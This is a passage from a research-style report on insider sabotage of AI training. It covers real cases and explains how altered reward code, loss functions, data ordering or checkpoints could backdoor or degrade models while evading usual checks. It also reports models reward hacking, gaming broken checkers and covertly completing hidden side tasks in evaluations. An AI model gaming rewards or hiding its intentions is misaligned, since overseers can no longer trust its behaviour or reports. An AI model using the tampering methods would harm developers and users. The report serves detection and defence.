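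A suspect machine has to be tested as part of the full training job. According to 虎嗅网, the Goku engineers took the suspect machine out of the cluster and tested its calculations and communication, and the results were normal. Such results don't rule out a problem, because a standard hardware test may never call the altered part of a library, and some faults appear only when many machines work together. Real hardware faults can also pass these tests. *MegaScale* reports that ByteDance's slow machines had looked normal in a simple speed test of single GPUs.

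Engineers also need to run the test long enough to trust the result. If a machine fails at random once a day on average, it has about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of getting through a day without a failure, even if the clean container changed nothing. Over three days, the chance falls to about 5%. At the rate alleged for Goku's worst weeks, one failure every two or three hours, nine hours without a failure would be about as convincing as those three days.

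Better monitoring would have helped engineers find the failing machine, but not the reason it failed. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that looks for the process holding up a hung job. It identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that they caused on purpose. An engineer would still have to decide whether to replace the server or examine its software.

Companies have good reason to replace a suspect machine without finding out what went wrong. Wan and colleagues deliberately remove more machines than necessary because thousands of GPUs may stand idle during a search for the exact cause. Replacing a tampered machine would also stop it from disrupting the run, at least until someone altered another. But if staff then reinstall the machine's software, they destroy the evidence. Saving a copy of the container before removing the machine would preserve that evidence with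 little effort.

### Who should investigate

The colleagues allege that Tian was in the group chat where engineers discussed Goku's failures and attended the daily debugging meetings. They say he heard what the team planned to check next and changed his code accordingly. The allegation appeared in the 2024 GitHub testimony and again in the open letter. 凤凰网 notes that, in his podcast interview, Tian did not say what he was doing while the team searched for the cause.

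Taking part in the debugging would not by itself incriminate him, since the team opened it to every relevant member. Chat and meeting records should make it fairly easy to check whether he did. The claim that he adapted the attacks is more serious and harder to establish. Investigators would need to compare the dates when the scripts changed with the dates when engineers announced their plans.

An open debugging group makes sense when the cause is a bad cable or a coding mistake, since anyone on the team may recognise the problem. But if a member is causing the faults, that person learns which checks are coming and can also influence how others interpret the results, as 凤凰网 points out, by suggesting explanations and affecting who investigates what. 虎嗅网 reports that repeated failures made many of the engineers doubt their own technical judgment and that nobody imagined the culprit might be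 in the meetings.

Security staff from outside the project should therefore help check for tampering. They could compare the installed software with official releases and read the login records without announcing it in the debugging chat. They would need logs that project members cannot edit, and they should report to someone outside the team. 凤凰网 similarly argues from the case that trust between colleagues is not enough to maintain access limits and audits on a shared cluster.

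Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so treating every crash as possible sabotage would be wasteful and unfair. A company could instead start these checks when ordinary debugging has not explained a fault after a fixed number of days, or as soon as an installed library differs from its official release without a recorded reason. An investigation could then begin without anyone having to accuse a colleague. Engineers could keep using the open debugging group for everything else.

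Investigators should also copy the evidence before they question anyone. According to the colleagues, the team leader asked Tian about the login a day before a colleague found the scripts, which gave him time to delete them. If he had deleted them, the team would have had only one altered library and a login record.

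## How common is insider sabotage of AI training?

Nobody can calculate a reliable rate of insider sabotage, because companies rarely disclose it and engineers can mistake it for ordinary faults. The clearest public case involving AI training, besides ByteDance's, took place at another Beijing company within weeks of Tian's dismissal.

### The Beijing deletion case

On 3 September 2024 an engineer, whom Chinese reports identify only by the surname Wang, deleted 89 TB of files belonging to another department. The fullest account is 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026), a reprint from 检察日报, a newspaper run by China's prosecutors. It covers the prosecutors' version at length and Wang's defence briefly, but a trial court accepted the prosecutors' version and an appeal court upheld the verdict.

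Wang worked on AI-generated short dramas. That summer his department moved its files to a new cluster and told staff three times that they would lose permission to use the old one. Wang confirmed that he had read the messages, but his old login still worked, and he used it to look for his department's folder on the old cluster. When he didn't find it, he opened a folder belonging to the AI games department, started deleting everything in it, and went home. The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it.

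The folder held models that generate and render 3D objects, along with their training data. According to the prosecutors, use of the cluster's chips fell from full load to zero. The games department stopped all development and spent nearly 20 days recovering most of the data.

Wang argued that he thought the old cluster was abandoned. The prosecutors cited chat messages in which he agreed to train models for an outsider on the company's chips and mentioned someone who had lost a job for misusing company resources. They concluded that he deleted the files to make room for this side work. The messages are strong evidence of the side work but weaker evidence that he knew the games department still needed its files. But he had opened another department's folder on a cluster he no longer had permission to use, so an innocent mistake is hard to believe.

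If the prosecutors are right about the motive, Wang wanted storage space and did not care what he destroyed. That makes the case a less clear example of disruptive tampering, though it still shows that one employee with a forgotten login can halt a company's model training.

### Criminal damage and breach of contract

In March 2026 the trial court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system and ordered him to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan (roughly $30,000). The appeal court upheld both the sentence and the payment in June. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026) describes the case as Beijing's first criminal case of damaging an AI model, and as the first time the courts had defined how criminal law protects an AI company's core assets.

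The prosecutors first had to show that the offence covered a training system. Chinese rules define a computer information system broadly, and an interpretation by the country's highest court and prosecutors' office includes any system that processes data automatically. The Beijing prosecutors argued that the servers, training software and data together fitted this definition. An expert who advised them added that the training system counted even though the models had not yet reached the market. This matters for other cases because an insider who tampers with training acts before the model is released.

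An accounting firm attributed more than 160,000 yuan of the loss to wages and more than 40,000 yuan to the computing power used in the recovery. The prosecutors argued that the computing power counted as part of the loss because the company had to use it to get the system working again.

ByteDance sued Tian in civil court and won only on breach of contract. Breach requires proof that someone broke an agreement, while a conviction for damaging a computer system requires proof of a deliberate act and sufficiently serious harm. In Wang's case, the Beijing prosecutors had unusually good evidence of both, because staff caught the deletion while it was running and the repair had a clear beginning and end. The tampering alleged at ByteDance was spread over weeks or months in which some runs would have failed anyway, so the damage it caused is much harder to isolate. The gap between Wang's prison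 sentence and the damages award against Tian may therefore reflect the evidence, and the decision by Wang's employer to go to the police seven weeks after the deletion, more than the seriousness of the acts.

It is unclear whether the offence would cover an altered optimizer or data loader, which can ruin a model while every machine keeps running. The prosecutors' reasoning could extend that far, since they argued that deleting the data had impaired the training function. But the Chinese legal scholars Yu Gaizhi and Song Can (2023) warn in *破坏计算机信息系统罪罪量要素的界定* that courts sometimes use the offence as a catch-all. They want courts to require interference with the system's normal operation, read "direct economic loss" strictly, and give somewhat more weight to how long the disruption lasted. Under that approach, months of failed runs might qualify even if the company could not prove a large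 loss, but a few spoiled experiments might not.

### The changes to Grok's prompt

A 2025 incident at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is closer to behavioural tampering, although it did not involve training. Early on 14 May, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A system prompt is text that the developer places before each conversation to steer the model's answers. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. The Decoder (2025) adds that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, and that it later published Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

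The evidence that an insider was responsible is xAI's own statement, and xAI had an interest in blaming an unauthorised change rather than its own decisions. Its admission that the review process failed is more credible, because it made the company look careless. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not disclose what happened to the staff involved.

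Users noticed this change quickly because Grok raised the subject where it made no sense. A change that affected only relevant questions could have lasted much longer. xAI could also undo the change by restoring the old prompt, whereas a developer whose model has learned an unwanted behaviour has to retrain it or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Even the effects of a prompt change can be hard to identify. Grok had also cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll, and when The Decoder reported this, xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible.

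### Sabotage at ordinary companies

Courts have examined sabotage more thoroughly in other industries. In March 2025, a US jury convicted software developer Davis Lu of intentionally damaging protected computers, and he later received a four-year prison sentence. *Kill-Switch Malware* (The Hacker News, 2025) cites a Cleveland.com report that his employer was Eaton, a power management company.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, Lu turned against the company after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. By August 2019 he had planted code that crashed servers and stopped people from logging in. He had also written a "kill switch" to lock out all users if the company disabled his account. It took effect in September, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands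 of users worldwide.

Lu put his initials in the name of the kill switch, which checked whether his account was still enabled. An insider who leaves that kind of evidence is easier to convict than a careful one, so saboteurs are probably more careful on the whole than the proven cases suggest. Prosecution is also slow. Lu was convicted more than five years after the attack, so any tampering with AI training in 2025 or 2026 may not lead to a verdict for years.

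Lu's code caused a visible breakdown. *Spotlight On* (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008), a report from CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, is a better source on changes that leave a system apparently working. It examines insiders who attacked their organisations by programming. One, an IT manager at a US state agency, disabled a single line of code that notified the security office whenever someone used a certain function, then committed fraud for more than two years without detection. Another, a programmer, added two lines to his employer's main product, a communications interface. Five months after he left, the product began inserting a stray letter into customers' data at random.

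These cases are the closest counterparts here to an altered reward function, which would also keep producing normal-looking scores. They show that an insider can change a program's results with a very small edit, but not that a similar edit to reward code would work as intended, because a model learns from scores over many updates, whereas the fraud depended on one missing message.

### Who sabotages systems, when and why

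Cappelli and colleagues found only 15 insiders who used programming among more than 200 cases in CERT's database. Five of the 15 were system administrators and only two were programmers. The others included two students, two consultants and a salesman. With so few cases, reclassifying one would change any percentage based on them by almost seven points.

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), by the US Secret Service and CERT, covered sabotage in US critical infrastructure, such as banking, energy and telecommunications, between 1996 and 2002. PropertyCasualty360 (2005) reports that the sample contained 49 incidents and that bad experiences at work triggered most of them. The press release *Secret Service and CERT Release Report Analyzing Acts of Insider Sabotage* describes the typical offender as a former employee who had received privileged access when hired and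 was motivated at least partly by revenge.

Most of the saboteurs in CERT's 2005 study had already left their employer when they acted, while ten of the 15 in Cappelli's CERT sample were still employed. This is probably because an insider can delete files through a forgotten account after leaving, but usually has to change code before leaving. Some of the ten set their code to run after they had gone. Current staff are therefore probably the greater concern for training code. Lu, Tian and Wang were all still working for the companies concerned when they acted, although Wang used access that he should already have lost.

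Revenge was the main motive in both samples, but its share in the 2005 study is inflated because Keeney and colleagues left out incidents committed mainly for money. Cappelli and colleagues chose their cases by method, so their split is more informative. Ten of the 15 insiders wanted revenge on their employer and four wanted money. ByteDance's allegation that Tian was angry about the allocation of resources fits this pattern. That is not evidence against him, because many people resent how their employer allocates resources and never damage anything.

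For the same reason, the statistics are a poor guide to picking out suspects. IT World Canada concluded from the CERT research that potential troublemakers should be easy to spot, and described them as disgruntled people who argue with colleagues and perform poorly. The research covered only offenders, so it cannot show how many other employees fit that description. Cappelli and colleagues found disgruntlement in nine of their 15 cases, or 60%. Suppose that rate applied at a company with 1,000 technical staff, where one is tampering with training and one in ten of the others is openly disgruntled. A disgruntled employee picked at random would be the saboteur less than 1% of the time.

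None of this research gives a rate of insider sabotage at AI developers. In a 2004 survey of 500 security and law enforcement executives, which Keeney and colleagues cite, 30% could not tell whether insiders or outsiders had caused the previous year's incidents. Of those who could, 29% reported at least one known or suspected insider attack. The survey covered electronic crime of every kind and is more than twenty years old.

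### Cases that never become public

Keeney and colleagues found their cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and they caution that the sample may not represent incidents missing from those sources. Companies may leave incidents unreported because the damage is too small to prosecute, they lack evidence, or they fear bad publicity.

The AI cases also became public without the companies volunteering the information. ByteDance confirmed its case after a rumour had spread. xAI explained the change to Grok after users had seen the results. Prosecutors publicised the Beijing deletion almost two years after it happened, and the reports still do not name the company. A developer that found tampering in an unreleased model, dismissed the person responsible and restored a checkpoint would face little pressure to tell anyone.

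Theft is easier to recognise than sabotage because copied files in an employee's possession are themselves evidence, while a company with a bad training run first has to discover that someone tampered with it. This may help explain why court cases against AI insiders also include theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* reports that a jury convicted Linwei Ding of taking thousands of pages of Google's AI trade secrets. A judge later overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit China, but OECD's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets; Economic Espionage Charges Overturned* (2026) notes that the theft conviction stands.

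Behavioural tampering is even harder to recognise. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop exploitable weaknesses on their own by learning misleading shortcuts from their data. So a developer who finds that a model responds strangely to a particular phrase could reasonably record it as a training flaw.

None of the cases described here involves an altered reward function. Even if no such case had ever become public, that would be weak evidence that none had happened. Suppose ten insiders had altered reward code and each incident independently had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be

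0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If 10% of incidents became public, there would be about a 4% chance of hearing nothing after 30 of them, so public silence would be good evidence against tampering on that scale. If only 1% became public, there would be a 37% chance of hearing nothing even after 100 incidents. The 10% and 1% figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured how often such incidents become public.

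## What happens to a model when its reward code is changed?

No public case involves an insider altering a reward function, so most evidence of the effects comes from developers' mistakes and experiments with deliberately wrong rewards. Even a small change can matter because of the arithmetic of training.

### How scores become updates

Many developers use group-based reinforcement learning, in which the model answers the same question several times and training compares the answers. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers using GRPO don't need to train a separate network to estimate how well the model can be expected to do.

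Each answer gets an advantage, which Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define as

advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect.

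Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right twice, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get advantages of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If someone flips the sign of the reward, all four advantages reverse, and training pushes the model towards wrong answers as strongly as it used to push it towards right ones.

Suppose all four answers are right, but an extra term in the reward code gives one of them 0.01 more. The mean rises to 1.0025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0043. Dividing by such a small number turns a tiny difference into a large advantage.

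| Rewards of the four answers | Mean reward | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| −1, −1, 0, 0 (sign flipped) | −0.5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.01, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0025 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1.01, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5025 | +1.01, +0.99, −1.00, −1.00 |

An extra 0.01 therefore has the same effect as an extra 1 when the answers are otherwise tied. When the group contains both right and wrong answers, as in the last row, the extra barely matters. Training code usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this hardly changes these numbers.

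Ties are common, however. If a model gets each answer right 90% of the time, independently, all four answers are right in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of groups. Early in training, with a 20% success rate, all four are wrong about 41% of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes ties even more frequent. The model normally learns nothing from a tied group because all the group's advantages are zero, so a small extra reward term can determine by itself what the model learns from that group.

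How far this applies depends on the method. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the extra 0.01 would produce advantages of only +0.0075 and −0.0025 and have a hundredth of the effect of an extra 1.

Legitimate reward functions also contain small terms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the reward behind DeepSeek's R1 model as an accuracy score plus 0.1 times a score for correct formatting, and calls the 0.1 "small enough not to dominate". That is true when some answers in a group are right and others wrong, but when they all have the same accuracy score, the formatting score alone determines the advantages, whatever its weight. A reviewer could easily approve a term multiplied by 0.01 as negligible, and would be wrong for a large share of the training data.

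### Why average reward is a weak check

Engineers commonly watch a chart of the average reward during a run. The extra 0.01 in the example raises the group's average by 0.0025. Egashira and colleagues used batches of 256 answers. At that size, the average reward of a model that is right 90% of the time typically varies by about 0.019 by chance, more than seven times as much. Even if the model learned to earn the extra on every answer, the average would rise by only 0.01. Smoothing the chart over many batches might reveal a shift of that size, but the model's accuracy also changes during training, and engineers couldn't tell from the chart which of the two had caused the shift.

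If the sign were flipped, the chart would plot the altered code's output, so the recorded average would climb from −0.5 towards 0 as the model learned to give wrong answers. An engineer who looked only at the direction of the curve would think that training was going well.

Developers should therefore log the total reward and each of its terms separately, and rescore stored rollouts term by term, since the altered code may have written the logs. If a rule-based checker gave the score, they should explain any mismatch, even one of 0.01. If a language model gave it, a second scoring will differ slightly anyway, so a small deliberate term is harder to distinguish from that variation. Comparing the mismatch with the spread of rewards within a group helps, because that spread determines how much the mismatch can affect training.

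### The sign error of 2019

The sign of a reward has already been flipped by accident, in work described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019). The researchers trained a language model to continue excerpts from books in a cheerful way. People compared four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices and scored the language model's text. Training also penalized the language model for drifting too far from ordinary language.

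While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to get the lowest possible rating. This alone would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for unnatural text, apparently in a way that left the penalty working, and the model kept writing natural English. The instructions had told human raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the opening.

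The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem after it finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop training, like the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull.

The ratings in this run were sound, but reading a few outputs would have exposed the problem immediately. A flipped sign is therefore a poor model for subtler changes, such as a term that favours one kind of correct answer over another, because each output would still look acceptable on its own.

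In 2023, Rando and Tramèr studied an attack in which someone submits malicious human ratings so that a secret trigger word later makes the model give harmful answers. The ratings affect the finished model only if the reward model learns to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to give those answers.

The 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues show how hard it would be to corrupt a reward model through dishonest ratings. The reward model was trained on at most 60,000 ratings, and the reinforcement learning that followed used two million answers. Their contractor, Scale AI, mixed in questions with known answers and dropped raters who did badly on them. But two raters chose the same continuation only 38% of the time on the cheerfulness task, when random choices would have agreed 25% of the time. A few dishonest ratings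 would look like ordinary disagreement, though they would have to outweigh many honest ones.

An edit to the code that applies the reward bypasses the raters, the screening and the reward model. When a rule-based checker scores maths or code, there may be no human ratings to poison.

### Reasoning exposed to reward code in 2026

Current models often write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Many try not to let it affect the reward, because a model that earned higher scores for nicer-looking reasoning could learn to leave out its real intentions.

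Anthropic disclosed in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had passed the chain of thought to the reward code in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

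Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed Mythos Preview, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to carry out a secret side task without being noticed, the success rate on long reasoning transcripts rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8%. The rise could have other causes, including Mythos Preview being more capable than those models.

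*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the error went unnoticed for a long time, since it reached three models. Redwood also points to an earlier, separate error in training Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of the samples, concentrated near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, but Redwood attributes this to unclear priorities at Anthropic.

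Redwood estimates that someone could have found the 8% error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of the inputs contain the fault, the chance that 100 random samples all miss it is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024,

or about 1 in 4,000. For a fault in 0.01% of inputs, the same 100 samples would find it only about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance would take roughly 30,000 samples. The reader also has to know that reasoning in the input is a mistake, as Redwood notes. It suggests an automatic test as well. Engineers could change only the reasoning in stored rollouts and check whether the score moves.

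That test works because everyone can name the feature that should not affect the score. If an insider altered the code, a team would have to guess which feature it rewards. Reading the inputs wouldn't help much, because they would be ordinary if the insider had changed how the code scores them.

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake. In some of the training for its recent models, the language models that grade answers could read the chain of thought. OpenAI found this by running a new automated detection system on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader accounted for 1.5% of rollouts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If, as Redwood suspects, that figure covers only part of the model's reinforcement learning, the share across all of it would be at most 1.5%.

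OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed about constant. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found no difference on that measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood mostly agreed, and thought the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. But it noted that the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively.

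Redwood's remaining concern is about effects too small to measure. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the rollouts that the affected grader scored, and the grader marked down only those. This would change the scores of 0.0015% of all rollouts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Averages would not reveal the change, but over a very large run the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed something worrying of this kind at about 3%. It asked OpenAI to report the difference in scores between graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. The advantage formula also divides by this standard deviation, so the average difference alone is a poor guide to how strongly training pushes the model.

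### Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

In these accidents, nobody knew how the model would have turned out without the error, except where OpenAI repeated the training. Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich could make that comparison throughout. They trained two small models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion weights, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always compute the right answer, so they could track the models' true accuracy alongside the score used in training. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then broke the checker in different ways and trained again.

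Moderate rates of random mistakes by the checker slowed the models' learning but, surprisingly, left their final accuracy about the same. Rejecting correct answers written in a common format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. In the most extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to reply in Chinese, and the other learned to add repetitive words that confused the program identifying the language.

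The effect was worse when the checker also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. The models stopped improving well below their usual accuracy. By about step 50 of 500, nearly every answer earned the full reward. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, as in the tied group in the first table, every advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. An engineer watching only the training reward would have seen an almost perfect result.

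In another test, the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their replies with it and still solved most problems, though their accuracy stalled. When it was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models started writing code-like text and making up its output. The researchers explain that training stalls when the rewarded habit usually goes with correct work. If the habit goes with bad work and is common at the start, training teaches the model to do badly, but if it is rare, it tends to fade.

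The overall error rate did not predict the damage. When the researchers halved the range of accepted wrong answers, keeping only those above the true value or only those below it, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, but training came out worse. The checker now pushed the models steadily in one direction. A developer who found a reward function 95% accurate on a fixed sample of answers would therefore learn little about its effect over a whole training run.

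Using the correct checker for one step in every ten largely rescued the runs that had stalled, while the runs that collapsed needed it for one step in every two. In most cases, though, the models kept the habit the broken checker had rewarded and combined it with correct reasoning. If a team finds altered reward code and simply restores the function and continues training, accuracy may recover while the habit remains, so resuming from a checkpoint saved before the change is safer.

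The ETH Zurich experiments used small models on one kind of task, and the researchers caution that real checkers have several flaws at once. The experiments also provide more evidence about how wrong rewards affect ability than about how they affect values or safety. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, examines safety in 15 models with 7 to 20 billion weights from families including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Training with GRPO and a reward that worked against safety removed the models' safety training while largely preserving their usefulness, measured on five safety and six general benchmarks. A developer that checked only general performance would have seen little wrong. The change was plain on the safety benchmarks because it affected the models' behaviour all the time and did not depend on a trigger.

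Rewards can also affect a model's behavior outside the tasks they apply to. Anthropic studied this in November 2025 using coding tasks from its own production training that had known loopholes. Researchers gave a model documents describing the loopholes, then trained it on the tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to coding. The experiment is less like an ordinary accident because the model did not have to find the loopholes itself. The result suggests that an insider's change to reward code may cause damage beyond what the insider intended.

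### What accidents can show about deliberate tampering

The accidental errors in reward code at Anthropic and OpenAI reached finished models, which is good evidence that faulty reward code can get through the normal procedures of leading AI companies. A deliberately hidden change would presumably be no easier to catch with the same procedures. OpenAI's scan shows that procedures can improve, though it was built to look for one specific fault.

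These cases are much weaker evidence on whether an insider could get the result they wanted. The 2019 model's behaviour was unplanned and came from a bug combined with the wording of the raters' instructions. Neither company can say exactly what exposing the reasoning did. Egashira and colleagues controlled every detail of their rewards, yet one word caused a stall and another caused a collapse. An insider would have the same difficulty, and could not rehearse at full scale without using many chips. *GRP-Obliteration* is the strongest evidence that an insider could succeed, since the researchers set out to produce a particular change and got it. However, they controlled the whole training process, while an insider's reward would be one influence among many in a production run.

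The known accidents are only those that someone found and a company chose to publish. An error that affects 8% of episodes is easier to find than a small reward term that applies to one kind of answer, so undiscovered errors are probably smaller or better hidden on average.

Software checks that would catch many intruders would have missed these errors. Banerjee and Aarne contrast poisoned data with code modifications, which security tools can flag. Such tools can compare the code that ran with the code the company approved. But the faulty code at Anthropic and OpenAI was presumably the approved code, and the comparison would also miss an insider's change that had passed review.

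As with an altered library, the code alone is not enough to establish intent. A stated reason for the change, or a series of similar changes by the same person, would be better evidence.

Reward hacking, the tendency of models to find loopholes in honest reward functions, would also make it harder for investigators to notice that there was something to explain. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that the loopholes models found became more complex and harder to detect as training grew. At the time, manual monitoring was the only general remedy. Anthropic has since tested automatic monitoring on realistic examples, and it flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. In one example it missed, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

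Even with such monitoring, Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release audits had not revealed how badly its models could behave. It has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward such behaviour. Engineers who find such a loophole naturally patch it and move on, but they could also look up when it entered the code and who added it. The cause will usually be an honest oversight, but checking takes little extra effort while they are already looking at the faulty code.

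## What can altered training code or checkpoints do, and would tests of the finished model show it?

An insider who leaves the reward code alone could still change the loss function, the order in which the model sees its training data, or a saved checkpoint. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on models far smaller than today's. Several of the altered models did about as well on ordinary tests as unaltered ones.

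### Backdoors in the loss function

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) imagined an attacker who could edit only the loss code and could not see the training data, watch the run or handle the finished model. A researcher on the project could normally do all of that, so the experiment probably understates what an insider could achieve.

During training, the altered code copied genuine examples, added a trigger to the copies and gave them the answer the attacker wanted. It then combined two losses:

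total loss = a × (loss on genuine examples) + b × (loss on altered copies).

Training lowers the total, so the model learns both its intended task and the hidden one. The right balance between a and b depends on the model and the data, which the attacker could not see, so the code calculated it during training. The altered copies existed only in the computer's memory, and the dataset on disk stayed clean.

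| Model's proper task | Trigger and hidden behaviour | Accuracy on the proper task, without → with the backdoor | Success of the hidden behaviour, without → with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photos, trained from scratch | A nine-pixel pattern produces the answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognising objects in photos, starting from a trained model | One pixel produces the answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
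| Counting the faces in a photo | One pixel makes the model identify particular people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | The name "Ed Wood" produces the answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The film review backdoor is the most relevant to language models because any reviewer who mentions the director sets it off, without anyone tampering with the input. Only a few of the 5,000 test reviews named him. If the backdoor had reversed the verdict on five of them, measured accuracy would have fallen by 0.1 percentage points. A tester who compared reviews with and without his name would have seen the problem immediately, but would have needed a reason to try that name.

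Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found ways to evade the backdoor detectors of the time, but they note that someone reading the code can find the change. Automated tests in 2020 would not have helped much, since those in three popular machine learning libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. Recalculating the loss on a few saved batches with a trusted copy of the function would expose the extra term. The altered code also slows training, but a team would notice only if it knew how long the run should take.

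The largest language model in these experiments had 82 million weights, and Reflection's 2026 model has about 6,000 times as many. The newer experiments below alter weights or random numbers rather than the loss, so there is only indirect evidence that a loss-code backdoor would work at current scale.

### The order of the training data

Training code usually shuffles the examples, because each batch pulls the weights in its own direction and later batches partly undo earlier ones. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. Examples of type A pull it towards 1, examples of type B pull it towards −1, and each step moves it a tenth of the way. If 100 examples of each type alternate, the weight never gets further than 0.1 from 0. If the same 200 examples are sorted so that all of type A come first, it ends almost exactly at −1.

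In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed how much damage this can do to real networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, normal training gave 90.5% accuracy on test images. Changing only the order of the batches lowered accuracy to between 78% and 80%. When the researchers also moved images between batches, the best version of the model reached about 30%, and later versions did little better than guessing. On a text classification task, reordering the batches made almost no difference, but regrouping the examples cut accuracy from 91% to between 57% and 89%, depending on the ordering rule.

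The models with reordered batches scored over 99% on their training images, compared with 95.5% in normal training. An engineer who watched only the training chart would have thought the run was going better than usual. The damage showed up in accuracy on images the models had not seen. When the attack lasted for only the tenth of 100 passes through the data, that accuracy was still about three points lower at the end.

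Ordinary practice limits some of this harm. In the runs that drew new batches for every pass through the CIFAR-10 data, reordering the batches typically lowered accuracy by about one point. The attack also used its first pass to rank the examples, but large language models usually see most of their pre-training text only about once, so the figures don't carry over directly to current pre-training.

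Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only genuine, correctly labelled images. They chose images whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of images containing a trigger. With access to the model under attack, a flag-like pattern spread over the whole image produced the chosen answer up to 91% of the time, though the rate varied widely between target answers. A trigger made of nine white lines reached at most 34%, against about 10% by chance. The attack required replacing some batches, so some images appeared more often than they should have. The repeats would appear in a log of the examples each process received.

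Tian's former ByteDance colleagues allege that he altered the code that shuffles the training data. Nobody has alleged that he chose an order to teach a model a particular behaviour, and a careless change would be far more likely to spoil a training run than to plant a backdoor.

### Edited checkpoints

Someone who can write to the checkpoint folder can change the weights without any training. Reese and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration, PoisonGPT, in which an altered language model was hidden on Hugging Face to spread false news.

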